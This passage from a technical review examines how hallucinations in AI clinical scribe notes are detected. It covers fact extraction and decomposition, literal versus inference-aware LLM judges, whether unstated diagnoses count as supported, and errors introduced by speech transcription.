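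Confidence intervals for these correlations depend heavily on what one resamples. Deutsch and colleagues calculated 95% intervals on half of their data and checked how often these contained the correlation in the other half. Intervals that allowed only for different source documents contained it in 58% to 73% of cases, compared with 82% to 98% for intervals that also allowed for different summarization systems. The natural errors in the Amazon study come from only four language models, so even if the correlations were exact for those four, adding a fifth that behaves differently could change them.

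Overlapping intervals do not show which of two methods is better, because both methods scored the same summaries and their errors may be correlated. Deutsch and colleagues recommend a permutation test, which randomly swaps the two methods' scores for the same summary and checks how often chance produces a gap as large as the observed one. This test could show whether fact alignment beats the single-prompt list. It would have to treat versions of the same consultation as a group, as *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* does when it resamples whole consultations instead of single notes.

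A more basic limit is that N is a total, so a checker that missed two hallucinations but flagged two supported facts would still match N and score well on the correlation. Testing whether a method flags the right facts requires comparing each flag with the actual errors. Leave-N-Out would be well suited to this, since the researchers chose which facts to delete.

### Why the deleted facts were a poor guide

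Part of the explanation may be that deletion produces only one kind of error, a statement without support. It does not create a wrong dose, a reversed answer or a treatment that the doctor had taken back. In the natural data, the scribes' label "misunderstanding" covers at least some errors of these other kinds.

FENICE should be good at detecting the first kind, because after a clean deletion no source sentence supports the fact and its score drops. With a misunderstanding, the conversation usually contains something close to the false statement, and an entailment model can wrongly score it as support. The same can happen with inferences, because the remarks that led the summarizing model to its conclusion are still in the transcript.

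The number of errors per summary could also matter, because correlations shrink when the quantity being measured varies little. Suppose a checker's count equals the true number of errors plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2. If the true numbers also have a standard deviation of 2, the correlation is 0.71. If natural errors are rare and the true numbers have a standard deviation of only 0.8, the correlation falls to 0.37, even though the checker is just as accurate. This could explain a general drop from one collection to the other, but not why FENICE's correlation fell by 0.35 and BioBERT alignment's by only 0.05.

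Length could explain more of that difference. In Leave-N-Out, N depends on how many facts the researchers deleted, whereas in natural data a longer summary has more opportunities for error. A checker that flagged every tenth fact, regardless of its content, would report 3 hallucinations in a summary with 30 facts and 6 in one with 60. If longer summaries contain more errors, this count would correlate with N even though the checker cannot detect hallucinations. Length would not raise the correlation for FENICE and AlignScore in this way, because their scores do not grow with length.

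BioBERT alignment's result is especially suspect because the method came first on natural errors despite the weaknesses of embeddings. Perhaps most natural errors in these summaries were additions unlike anything in the conversation, which embeddings can catch. Or the count may partly measure the length of the summary. Comparing every method with a plain count of the facts in each summary would help separate these explanations.

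Detectors developed on artificial errors sometimes work on real ones. *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinations in scientific peer reviews, used a language model to insert errors into reviews and trained detectors on the result. It then tested the detectors on 1,161 authentic reviews, in which annotators had found 20 genuine hallucinations. The best detector found all 20, but with a false-positive rate of 22.1%. If each of the 20 was in a different review, that means around 250 false alarms, or about 13 for every real error, which would be a burden for anyone who had to check them.

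Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025), in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, took a similar approach with medical text. They told a language model to write outputs with no errors, subtle errors, errors that might affect a decision or errors that could cause harm. A second model graded each output, and the researchers kept the examples where the grade matched the instruction. Training on these examples raised the average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) from 66.2% to 82.8% for classifying outputs as safe or unsafe, with physicians' judgements as the reference. The test included 85 summaries of ACI-BENCH dialogues, and summarising these dialogues was not one of the training tasks.

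This is good evidence that models can learn physicians' standards without physicians' labels. It is weaker evidence about natural errors, because Aali and colleagues also used instructed error levels to generate the outputs that the physicians judged, so many of the errors were deliberate.

### Why did the full transcript do worse?

Transcript lookup had a lower correlation than fact alignment by a language model, both on removed facts (0.22 against 0.43) and on natural errors (0.16 against 0.36). This is surprising because lookup gives the language model everything that was said, while fact alignment gives it a list that may have gaps or mistakes.

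The conversation may have been too long and disordered for the models to process well. Extraction first turns it into short statements in the same form as the summary facts, which makes the later comparison much easier.

Leniency is another plausible cause. A model that is given the whole conversation about a painful knee may mark "likely osteoarthritis" as supported. A list of extracted facts contains the pain, the stairs and the ibuprofen but no diagnosis, so the same statement has no match. Since BN and colleagues count inferences as errors, the stricter comparison agrees better with their N. Part of that advantage could disappear under the rules of *CARE*, which accept clinical interpretation. Leniency would not explain the gap on removed facts unless the models also accepted statements whose evidence was gone, perhaps because the statements sounded medically plausible.

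This comparison is also less informative today because the Amazon study used language models from 2024, and models have since become far better at using long texts. Checkers built in 2026 commonly read the whole transcript. For example, Fox and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 the full note and the full transcript to verify candidate errors in notes from commercial scribes.

Newer results suggest that reading the whole transcript is less of a problem for judges than it was. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested eight judge designs that each read the transcript and the note together. The test used 202 pairs of notes, each with one clean note and one containing a single added or altered fact. It measured how often the judge gave the flawed note the worse score, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.5. With the judge model's reasoning switched off, the eight designs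 scored between 0.79 and 0.94. The best design asked the model only to rate the transcript's support for the note from 0 to 10, and combined eight answers.

These figures are not comparable with the correlations in the Amazon study, because a judge that can tell a flawed note from an error-free version of it may not be able to count the errors in a note. In a clinic, there is also no error-free version to compare against. The same researchers also tested one of their designs on MEDEC, a set of clinical texts with errors labelled by physicians, this time without any source document. It scored 0.83 at ranking flawed texts below their corrected versions. But when it judged texts one at a time, it caught only 51% of the flawed ones at a threshold that also flagged 10% of the correct ones.

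Moving from artificial to real errors was a problem here too, at least for omissions. None of the thresholds the researchers set on their benchmark carried over to real notes from commercial scribes. A hospital adopting such a checker would therefore have to set the threshold again, using its own notes and the errors people have found in them.

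## What counts as one fact, and how much does extraction change the result?

An atomic fact contains one piece of information, but researchers haven't agreed on how much information counts as one piece. *Molecular Facts* (2024) points out that they rarely define the term rigorously. In one of its examples, a sentence saying that an athlete was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986 could count as one fact or as three, about the medal, the event and the year. The average number of facts per biography ranges from 20.2 with one published method to 32.9 with another.

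*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) takes a firmer definition from the philosopher Bertrand Russell, for whom an atomic fact was a property of one individual or a relation between individuals. If events also count as individuals, then the knee patient taking ibuprofen is an event, and its drug, dose and frequency can each be a separate fact. This gives a principled smallest unit, but the smallest unit isn't necessarily the best one to check.

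### One sentence, several counts

Suppose the scribe had written "Takes ibuprofen 600 mg twice daily for knee pain". The patient said 400 mg and gave no schedule, so both the dose and the frequency are wrong. Here are four defensible ways to split the sentence:

| Split | Facts | Unsupported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Drug with dose and frequency; drug with reason | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
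| Drug; dose; frequency; reason | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Takes a medicine; it is ibuprofen; dose; frequency; it is for pain; the pain is in the knee | 6 | 2 | 0.67 |

Every row uses the same sentence, yet the count doubles and precision rises from 0 to 0.67. The last increase comes only from splitting the correct parts into smaller pieces.

Overlapping facts can also raise the count. If an extractor writes both "takes ibuprofen 600 mg" and "takes 600 mg for knee pain", the wrong dose counts twice. *MedScore* (2025), a method for checking medical answers, warns that repeated claims can push a score up or down artificially. Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, measures repetition by grouping facts that entail one another and calculating the entropy of the groups:

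E = −Σ p log p

Here p is each group's share of the facts. Four distinct facts score 1.39, but if two of them paraphrase each other, the score falls to 1.04. Longer texts tend to score higher, so the measure is mainly useful for comparing different splits of the same text.

The result also depends on how a checker combines facts from different parts of a note. The system in *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026) extracts claims from each section of a SOAP note, checks them against the transcript and pools the results. Suppose the Subjective section yields 30 claims and the other three yield 5 each, and the only unsupported claims are 2 in the Plan. The pooled precision is 43/45, or 0.96, but the Plan's precision is 0.6. The system also uses a stricter extraction prompt for the Plan, which leaves out standard phrases and forward-looking reasons, so an invented reason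 for a future test might never reach the checker.

### How much do extractors differ on clinical notes?

The most direct clinical evidence comes from FACTEHR, a dataset that Munnangi and colleagues built to test extraction. It contains 2,168 notes from three hospital systems in Boston, San Francisco and Palo Alto, including procedure notes, nursing notes, progress notes and discharge summaries. Four language models split the notes into facts. GPT-4o then answered 987,266 entailment questions about whether each note supported the facts extracted from it, and whether the list of facts supported each sentence of the note.

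| Model | Facts per sentence, discharge summaries | Facts per sentence, nursing notes | Fact precision, nursing notes | Fact recall, nursing notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.30 | 2.37 | 97.5% | 88.9% |
| o1-mini | 1.55 | 2.42 | 96.6% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.98 | 2.05 | 93.2% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.60 | 1.58 | 84.1% | 56.6% |

On discharge summaries, o1-mini wrote 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as Llama. An average below one fact per sentence suggests that the extractor skipped material, and Llama produced facts for only about 20% of the sentences in discharge summaries and progress notes.

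Fact recall also varied far more across models than fact precision. On nursing notes, the best and worst models were 13 percentage points apart on precision but 32 points apart on recall. So most of what the extractors wrote was in the note, but they differed greatly in how much they left out. With the weighted version of recall, the recall gap was still 23 points.

Munnangi and colleagues' averages only partly support their conclusion that more facts do not mean better coverage. On both nursing and procedure notes, the two models that wrote the most facts also had the highest recall, and Llama wrote the fewest facts and had the lowest recall. The conclusion fits GPT-4o and o1-mini better, because o1-mini wrote more facts than GPT-4o on discharge summaries without a clear overall advantage.

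Clinicians also reviewed extractions from 20 notes and found only 5% of the extractions complete. Some extractions from long notes had gaps despite containing more than 200 facts. The reviewers judged every GPT-4o fact they checked to be correct, but 12% did not make sense on their own and 12% were not atomic. They accepted only 45% of Llama's facts, whereas Llama's precision on nursing and procedure notes was about 84% when GPT-4o was the judge. The review was small, which may explain some of the gap, but GPT-4o may also have been too lenient. In a larger comparison, clinicians rejected about one in seven of the pairs it had accepted.

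These extractors date from 2024, and newer models probably miss fewer facts. But FACTEHR contains written notes, and a conversation full of half-sentences and corrections may well be harder to split.

### What does a missed fact do to the count?

If the extractor misses a hallucinated fact in the summary, nobody checks it and the count is too low. A missed transcript fact can make the count too high, as with the stairs in the knee note. A simple model shows how these errors combine. Let n be the number of facts in the summary and h the number of hallucinations among them. Let s be the share of summary facts that the extractor finds, and t the share of the relevant transcript facts that it finds. If misses are random and the comparison itself is perfect, the expected count is:

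H = s·h + s·(n − h)·(1 − t)

The first term is the hallucinations the method catches, and the second is false alarms. If a note has 40 facts, 2 of them hallucinated, and s and t are both 0.9, the method catches 1.8 hallucinations on average but also raises 3.4 false alarms, so about two thirds of its flags are wrong. With s and t at 0.95, there are still about as many false alarms as real errors.

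The actual result is probably somewhat better, because misses are not random. An extractor and a note writer are both likely to keep the main complaint and drop the small talk, so the transcript facts that matter for the note should be easier than average to extract. Still, real errors are rare enough that missing even a small share of transcript facts can produce more false alarms than there are errors. Looking up each note fact directly in the transcript avoids these misses.

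The second term also grows with the length of the summary, so facts missing from the transcript's list are one possible source of the length effect that may have raised fact alignment's correlations.

An extractor can also change a fact instead of missing it. Huang describes a generated text with a false statement about a man's birth. If the extractor rewrites the statement with the correct date, the score goes up although the text is still wrong. A clinical extractor could similarly change an unusual dose to the usual one. A filter like the one in FIZZ should catch such changes.

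### What gets lost when a fact leaves its sentence?

Splitting can also produce a fact that looks fine but has a different meaning from the original. Some invented examples:

| Lost element | Original | Faulty fact |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Denies chest pain or breathlessness" | The patient has breathlessness |
| Time | "Took warfarin until March" | The patient takes warfarin |
| Speaker | "Her sister thinks it is gout" | The patient has gout |
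| Condition | "Stop ibuprofen if your stomach hurts" | The patient should stop ibuprofen |
| Referent | "It swelled after the injection" | It swelled |

A faulty fact in the summary's list can cause a false alarm, while a faulty or invented fact in the transcript's list can hide a hallucination.

*MedScore* gives examples of such errors, which GPT-4o-mini made when splitting medical answers using the FActScore approach. They include omitted conditions, vague references and claims that were not in the answer. To prevent such errors, the extraction prompt in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) tells the model to preserve negation, uncertainty, values and dates, among other things.

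Causal links are harder to preserve. For example, a patient says that her stomach was upset last week and that she stopped ibuprofen because her knee felt better, but the note reads "Stopped ibuprofen because of stomach upset". An extractor may split this into "the patient stopped ibuprofen" and "the patient had an upset stomach". The transcript supports both facts, so the count of unsupported facts is zero, but a doctor who later reads the note may think that she can't tolerate the drug. The hallucinations that Asgari and colleagues found included invented causes.

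One solution is to keep the link as part of the fact. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) trains an extractor on general text and requires it to identify causal links, time relations and negations before it splits a sentence. *MedSNIP* (Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) goes further and groups related facts into "snippets", such as a diagnosis and the findings that support it. The study grouped 5,755 atomic facts from 276 answers to medical questions into 2,524 snippets, then had six language models label both the snippets and the atomic facts as true or false.

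With GPT-5.4 as the checker, F1 for finding false statements was 0.43 with human-made snippets and 0.32 with atomic facts. For causal and conditional chains, it was 0.39 and 0.30. All six models did better with human-made snippets than with atomic facts. With snippets that GPT-5.4 made by its standard two-step method, only GPT-5.4 improved significantly over atomic facts, and four of the other five models did worse than with atomic facts.

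The text is medical, but in the main tests the models judged one statement at a time from their own knowledge, without a source document, so the task differs from checking a note. Some of the improvement may also come from the scoring, because merging facts probably makes false units a larger share of the total, and F1 tends to rise with that share.

Grouping facts can hide a wrong detail among correct ones, so Iqbal and colleagues keep a false fact separate when true facts surround it. Their annotators could do this because they had physicians' labels for every fact, but a checker for a new note has no labels showing in advance which fact is false.

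*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) is a compromise between splitting and grouping. It keeps a central statement and attaches details such as time or place as qualifiers. The checker receives them together but marks the part that is wrong. The central statement counts as one unit, and so does each qualifier. For the ibuprofen sentence, the central statement would be "the patient takes ibuprofen", with dose, frequency and reason as qualifiers. Two of the four units are wrong, so the score is 0.5 instead of 0. The method also counts a repeated qualifier only once.

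On 157 biographies, TriQua's scores had a correlation of about 0.9 with human scores. Their average error was roughly 4% to 10% smaller than that of VeriScore, which keeps the details inside each claim. The gain is modest, and biographies are easier than consultations. But TriQua's format seems well suited to prescriptions, which consist of a drug and its details.

### Making each fact stand alone

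The usual remedy for a lost referent is decontextualisation, which means rewriting a fact so that it makes sense without the surrounding text. Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, illustrate it with a sentence about Albert Einstein. Splitting the sentence leaves "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921", and a repair step replaces "He" with Einstein's name.

*CREDENCE* also tests whether every name, date and number in the original appears somewhere in the extracted facts. The Einstein example passes this test even before the repair, because the name is in the other fact. The test would also miss swapped doses in a sentence about two drugs, since all the names and numbers would still be there.

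Decontextualisation can introduce new errors. When a patient with a sore knee and an upset stomach says "it's worse at night", the extractor has to choose what "it" means. A wrong choice produces a fact that looks complete and shows no sign of the error.

The added context can also repeat an error across several facts. Suppose the knee note says "left" instead of "right". An extractor that makes every fact self-contained may turn that one wrong word into three unsupported facts: the left knee hurts, the left knee has hurt for two weeks, and stairs make the left knee worse.

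Two recent checks of extraction, both outside human medicine, had encouraging results. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 extracted claims and found one that misstated the original and 13 (3.2%) that needed more context. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers to veterinary questions, reports extraction problems in 11 of 120 segments of text. Correcting them changed the scores of those 11 segments by 0.07 on average, or by 0.006 when averaged over all 120. The effect on an average score is therefore small, but a single changed fact could still matter to a clinician reading one note.

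Iqbal and colleagues rewrote atomic facts to stand alone, without grouping them. This recovered 94% of the improvement from snippets when the snippet contained a single fact, but only 26% when it combined several, because rewriting can supply a missing name but not a missing reason.

*MiniCheck* (2024), a paper on training small models to check statements against documents, found no benefit from decontextualisation, which means rewriting each statement so that it makes sense on its own. GPT-4 rewrote between 11% and 57% of the statements in each of seven datasets, mostly of general text. GPT-4's accuracy as a checker did not change, and none of the seven smaller checkers improved. The cost of running GPT-4 on the full benchmark rose from $107 to $161.

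One reason may be that the source document often makes a vague statement clear enough. A model that reads the whole transcript can also use that context. Embeddings compare two short facts with no other context, so self-contained facts probably matter more for aligning facts by embeddings than for looking them up in the transcript.

### Is splitting worth it at all?

*MiniCheck* also gives reason to doubt the basic idea of splitting. The study combined ten datasets in which people had labelled statements as supported or unsupported by a document, then compared two procedures. In one, a checker judged each whole statement. In the other, a language model first split the statement into atomic facts, usually two to four, and the statement passed only if every fact passed. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported statements accepted and the share of unsupported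 statements rejected.

Splitting text into individual facts raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy from 75.3% to 75.6%. AlignScore gained 1.1 points, the best MiniCheck model lost 1.4, and one version of SummaC lost 3.3. Because each fact needs its own check, splitting multiplied time and cost by two to four. *MiniCheck* recommends against splitting unless it clearly improves accuracy.

Requiring every fact to pass helps explain the poor result. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported facts, and its errors are independent, it will reject about 19% of fully supported statements with four facts (1 − 0.95⁴). Any improvement from checking simpler facts has to offset these wrong rejections.

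This is a serious objection to splitting if the aim is to decide whether a sentence contains an error. But the test required only a yes or no, so it doesn't show that a checker can count errors without splitting. *MiniCheck* acknowledges that splitting helps to locate an error. Knowing which parts are wrong may justify the extra processing when a clinician has to correct "Takes ibuprofen 600 mg twice daily for knee pain".

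Later research suggests that the benefit depends on the evidence each fact comes with. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, studied rumours on Twitter. They split 399 complex claims into 1,169 smaller ones, and annotators selected the passages of news articles that bore on each. A language model then judged the original claims in three ways:

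| Input | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole claim with all its evidence | 0.564 |
| Smaller claims, each with all the evidence | 0.587 |
| Smaller claims, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two possible answers, true and false. Only the improvement in the last row was statistically significant. In both rows with smaller claims, the model also received the correct verdict on each smaller claim, which no real checker has. Without those verdicts, giving each smaller claim its own evidence scored 0.549, slightly worse than not splitting. When the model predicted the verdicts itself, it scored 0.596 with separate evidence for each smaller claim and 0.434 when every smaller claim came with all the evidence.

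So separate evidence helps only if the verdicts on the smaller claims are reasonably reliable. Akhter and colleagues also tested splitting on two other fact-checking datasets, for which they had neither separate evidence nor verdicts for the smaller claims. Splitting lowered macro-F1 from 0.755 to 0.688 on one dataset and made no significant difference on the other.

In the Amazon study, fact alignment did better than transcript lookup, which fits the pattern Akhter and colleagues found. However, they studied rumour checking, a very different task, and did not test transcripts.

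The best size for a fact also depends on the model that checks it. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, measured size by what they call atomicity:

atomicity = log₂(number of pieces of information)

A statement containing one fact has an atomicity of 0, and a statement containing four has an atomicity of 2. Lu and colleagues merged facts from biographies in pairs to create statements of different sizes, then tested several checkers on them. A Llama 3 model with retrieved evidence was most confident about single facts, while a smaller model trained for fact-checking was most confident about statements containing four facts.

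They then trained a system to keep splitting a statement for as long as this made the checker more confident. For statements with two or four pieces of information, it raised confidence by an average of 0.07 over existing methods. Accuracy did not always rise with confidence. It rose by 0.12 on text from Perplexity's AI search engine, but on biographies written by ChatGPT it hardly improved and sometimes fell. For biography statements with four pieces of information and retrieved evidence, accuracy was 0.65, compared with 0.84 for the FActScore method.

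Magomere and colleagues compared several extractors on biographies and answers to general questions:

| Extractor | Average facts per text | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore prompt | 22.92 | 65.5% |
| VeriScore prompt | 8.33 | 69.8% |
| Magomere and colleagues | 8.14 | 71.8% |
| Lu and colleagues | 1.66 | 65.9% |

The extractors that produced about eight facts did best, but they also differed in their prompts and training, so the number of facts may not be the cause. FActScore's facts overlapped heavily, which would add work and noise whatever the size of each fact.

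Splitting too little had a more worrying effect. On a set of long chatbot answers, the checker detected only 8% of the unsupported answers when it used the few large facts from the system by Lu and colleagues, compared with 50% when it used the smaller facts from Magomere and colleagues. Yet the larger facts had the higher macro-F1 on this set (67.6% against 59.2%), so choosing an extractor by that score alone would have meant choosing the one that missed almost every unsupported answer.

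## When is a fact supported if nobody said it aloud?

Once a checker has a list of facts, it has to decide which ones the transcript supports. This is difficult because clinicians rarely write down exactly what people said. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), a study by Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software, includes an example. A man tells his doctor about three weeks of burning stomach pain that "goes up into my chest". He takes Zestril for his blood pressure and ibuprofen for his knee, and his father had ulcers. The doctor examines his abdomen, stops the ibuprofen and orders tests, but never names a diagnosis.

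In the AI-written note, the pain "radiates retrosternally" (behind the breastbone) and the patient takes lisinopril, the generic name for Zestril. Both details only reword what was said. But the note also describes him as "alert, in no acute distress", a stock phrase for someone who looks reasonably well, and gives his diagnosis as peptic ulcer disease. Nobody said either of those things, though a doctor might well agree with both.

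Maynez and colleagues define hallucination to exclude paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the source. They don't specify who the reader is, and a doctor can infer much more from this conversation than a layperson can.

### A literal judge and a lenient one

The Augnito researchers had a language model write SOAP notes from 100 anonymized transcripts, which covered cardiology, dermatology, family medicine and other specialties. They sort the claims in a note into tiers:

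| Tier | In the conversation | In the note | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct statement | "I have a headache" | Headache | Supported |
| 2a. Paraphrase | Pain after every meal | Postprandial pain | Supported |
| 2b. Brand or generic name | Glucophage | Metformin | Supported |
| 3. Inference | Burning stomach pain, takes antacids | Likely peptic ulcer disease | Supported |
| 4. Speculation | No family history | Family history of diabetes | Hallucinated |
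| 5. Contradiction | Denies alcohol | An alcohol-related problem | Hallucinated |

They then compared two LLM judges. The literal judge had to mark a claim as hallucinated unless somebody had stated it directly. The inference-aware judge could also accept paraphrases, reasonable clinical inferences and standard summary phrases. It follows these steps for each claim:

1. State the claim.
2. Search the facts from the conversation, under all four SOAP headings, for a direct mention, synonym or paraphrase.
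3. If there is one, accept the claim and stop.
4. If not, ask whether the claim is a reasonable inference, a standard summary or a more technical wording. If so, accept it and stop.
5. Otherwise, mark the claim as hallucinated and give the reason.

For each claim, the system also searches SNOMED CT (a large vocabulary of clinical terms and how they relate), ICD-10 (the World Health Organization's classification of diseases) and lists of drug names, then adds the results to this judge's prompt. The results can show, for example, that Zestril and lisinopril are the same drug, or that a group of symptoms fits a recognized diagnosis.

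The judge must still reject any drug, dose, frequency or duration with no equivalent in the facts, and any test or procedure that nobody mentioned. It must also reject any contradiction and any diagnosis that the symptoms don't suggest.

The mean hallucination rate was 35.2% with the literal judge, 9.1% with the inference-aware judge and 10.4% with human annotators. The researchers conclude that most of the literal judge's flags came from the evaluation's design rather than errors in the notes.

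### Do the matching averages settle it?

Similar averages don't show that the judge and the annotators flagged the same claims. The study doesn't report how often the judge agreed with the annotators on individual claims, or how well the annotators agreed with one another. It attributes the remaining gap of 1.3 percentage points to normal variation between annotators but doesn't measure that variation.

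The researchers also changed the prompt and added the reference works at the same time, so their separate effects are unknown. A third change fixed a malfunction in the literal judge, which could not connect different sections of a note. It would flag a mention of the patient's penicillin allergy in the Plan even though the allergy was among the facts under Subjective. Fixing this would lower the rate under any definition of support. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* attributes the drop from 35.2% to 9.1% to the criterion. That is probably right for much of the drop, but the study's design can't confirm it.

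The literal judge was also easy to improve on. It rejected "nausea without emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting", a rejection that the definition by Maynez and colleagues would not require. In the stomach pain example, the researchers list ten claims that the literal judge flagged and the inference-aware judge accepted. Five are translations into medical language or generic drug names, and the other five are inferences. If that split is typical, a good part of the drop comes from accepting translations, which few people would oppose, and that part is little help in deciding whether inferences should count as supported.

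The same example suggests that the inference-aware judge is too lenient. Its instructions allow "in no acute distress" if the patient's vital signs are normal, but nobody mentions vital signs in the conversation. It also accepts a plan to consider referral to a stomach specialist because guidelines recommend it, although the doctor never mentioned a referral. The researchers defend an order for HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes, on similar grounds when a patient has classic symptoms, even though a guideline can't show what the doctor decided and their own rules reject any test that nobody mentioned.

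The researchers' list of checked claims also omits the note's "15 pack-year history" of smoking. The patient said only that he had smoked for about fifteen years. A pack-year means a pack of cigarettes a day for a year, so the figure depends on a daily amount that he never gave. The list does include two fabrications that both judges caught, a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides, but neither appears in the printed note. They are weak evidence that the lenient judge still catches the errors that models make in practice.

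The tiers don't help much with a case like the pack-years. The tier 4 example is a family history that the patient explicitly denied, which is really a contradiction. So the scheme has no example of a plausible guess that goes too far, which is where a checker most needs guidance.

Augnito also has a commercial interest in the result, because a lenient standard makes documentation software look better. That doesn't refute the argument, but it is a reason to want to see the judgements on individual claims. The study makes a strong case against requiring a literal match, but it does not show that 9.1% is the right rate.

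### Whose inference is it?

Physicians do interpret what patients tell them, as the Augnito researchers point out in arguing that a good note must do the same. But a doctor who writes "peptic ulcer disease" after a consultation is recording their own judgement. If a language model writes it, the signed note presents the model's guess as the doctor's judgement.

Even a reasonable guess can be wrong about what the doctor thinks. The doctor in the example may have suspected simple irritation from the ibuprofen and ordered the tests to find out. The note lists peptic ulcer disease without "likely" or "possible", so a colleague who reads the record later may take it as an established diagnosis. Medical reference works can't prevent this, because they can show that a diagnosis fits the symptoms but not that the patient has it or that the doctor has made it.

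*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* prints the prompt of another judge that allows some inference but is stricter about diagnoses. It mainly tests whether the note would give a clinician a meaningfully different understanding of the patient than the transcript supports. If the doctor said the heart sounds were clear, the note can expand this to "no murmurs, gallops, or rubs". But if a patient has had chest pain for about a year and the doctor orders heart tests, the note cannot call it "stable angina", because the tests are meant to establish whether that is the diagnosis. A diagnosis of peptic ulcer disease would probably fail for the same reason. So two judges that both accept clinical inference could disagree about the diagnosis, the most important line in the note.

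Normal findings raise a similar problem. "No murmurs, gallops, or rubs" is more specific than what the doctor said, but the doctor did listen to the heart and report the result. A stock phrase is more dangerous when the doctor reported no finding aloud, because it can record an examination that never took place. Two commercial scribes made this error in notes they wrote from telephone calls.

Clinicians don't always accept such phrases. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes a test the province used to choose AI scribes. Every vendor received the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals reviewed the resulting notes. They found hallucinations in notes from 9 of the 20 products that the province later approved. These included "no masses found" when nobody had discussed masses, and blood tests and therapy referrals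 that nobody had mentioned. A judge that accepts standard summaries and guideline-based plans could accept all of these as supported. Two recordings are far too few to estimate how often this happens.

The annotators in the Amazon study also counted inferences as errors. That seems the safer default when a clinician is about to sign a note, because confirming a diagnosis they already had in mind takes a moment, while a wrong diagnosis that nobody notices can stay in the record for years. When comparing two models, though, the same default would penalize the one that writes more like a doctor.

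### A third label

A checker can serve both purposes if it labels inferences separately. The knee note has seven stated facts, one inferred fact (the likely osteoarthritis) and two unsupported facts. Reporting all three numbers lets readers calculate the precision with or without inferences. It also shows how much of the difference between two published rates could come from counting inferences differently. Paraphrases and generic drug names should count as stated, since they add no information.

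Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* describes a finer scale that the company, which sells an ambient scribe, uses internally. Its five categories are directly supported, reasonable inference, questionable inference, unmentioned, and contradicted. An inference is reasonable if most clinicians would confidently draw it from the transcript alone, and questionable if other interpretations are also plausible. Reviewers rate the severity of a claim separately, so a questionable inference about a trivial matter counts as less serious than one that could change treatment.

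The extra labels don't remove the disagreement. In Abridge's example, a doctor and patient discuss continuing metformin and monitoring HbA1c, and the note mentions diabetes, which the company calls a reasonable inference. But doctors also prescribe metformin for prediabetes and may monitor HbA1c there too, so some clinicians might call the inference questionable. Abridge acknowledges that clinicians may disagree about such cases. Disagreeing over "reasonable" and "questionable" does less harm than disagreeing over "supported" and "hallucinated", because both of the first two labels mark the claim as an inference.

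The idea also fits how doctors think about their notes. Bahamonde (2026) argues in *AI hallucinations in medicine are more than made-up facts* that a medical note separates observation, inference and verification, and that an unverified statement is not necessarily false.

A hospital could go further and require the checker to list the remarks behind each inference. For peptic ulcer disease, the list would include the pain after meals, the daily ibuprofen and the father's ulcers, and the doctor could decide whether they were enough to support the diagnosis. For "in no acute distress", the checker would have no vital signs to list. For the pack-years, it would have the fifteen years of smoking but no daily amount.

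### When the transcript is wrong or incomplete

So far, the transcript has served as a reliable record of the consultation. But as the misheard heart drug showed, a fact can match the transcript and be false, and other facts are true but have no match:

| What happened | Fact in the note | Check against the transcript | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software lost the "not" in "not painful" | The eye is painful | Supported | No |
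| The software added "I take Metformin" | The patient takes metformin | Supported | No |
| The doctor saw a swollen knee but didn't mention it | The knee is swollen | Unsupported | Yes |
| The patient's age is only in the record | The patient is 54 | Unsupported | Yes |

The example of the lost "not" comes from *WER is Unaware* (2025). A doctor asks whether the patient's eye is painful, and the patient replies, "Well it's not painful, just a bit gritty." One transcript of this reply has only "Well it's painful". Another has "not painful, just bit gritty that's all", which also has errors but keeps the meaning.

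The usual measure of transcription quality, word error rate (WER), can't distinguish these two transcripts. WER is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The patient spoke eight words. The transcript that reverses the answer leaves out five, and the harmless one leaves out three and adds two, so both have a WER of 5/8, or 62.5%. A low average WER therefore doesn't guarantee that the transcript is safe to use as a source.

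In the metformin example from *Beyond WER*, with background noise, the speech recognition software added a question about blood in the stool and the words "I take Metformin" to a patient's remark about an aching ankle. If the note then listed metformin, even a checker that requires an exact quote would accept it, because those words are in the transcript.

Drug names and doses are especially prone to error. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) points out that one wrong word can change a drug, unit or quantity, and that a recording doesn't show the package, so the words can't be checked against it. In the Ontario test, 12 of the 20 approved products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.

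Such reports usually don't show at which step the error arose, which determines whether a checker could have caught it. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, describes a patient in England whose test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a certain kind of nerve damage. The scribe dropped "null", leaving the patient with a diagnosis of nerve damage. Comparing the note with the transcript should reveal the error if the language model lost the word while drafting, but not if the speech recognition software lost it, because the transcript would then support the false diagnosis.

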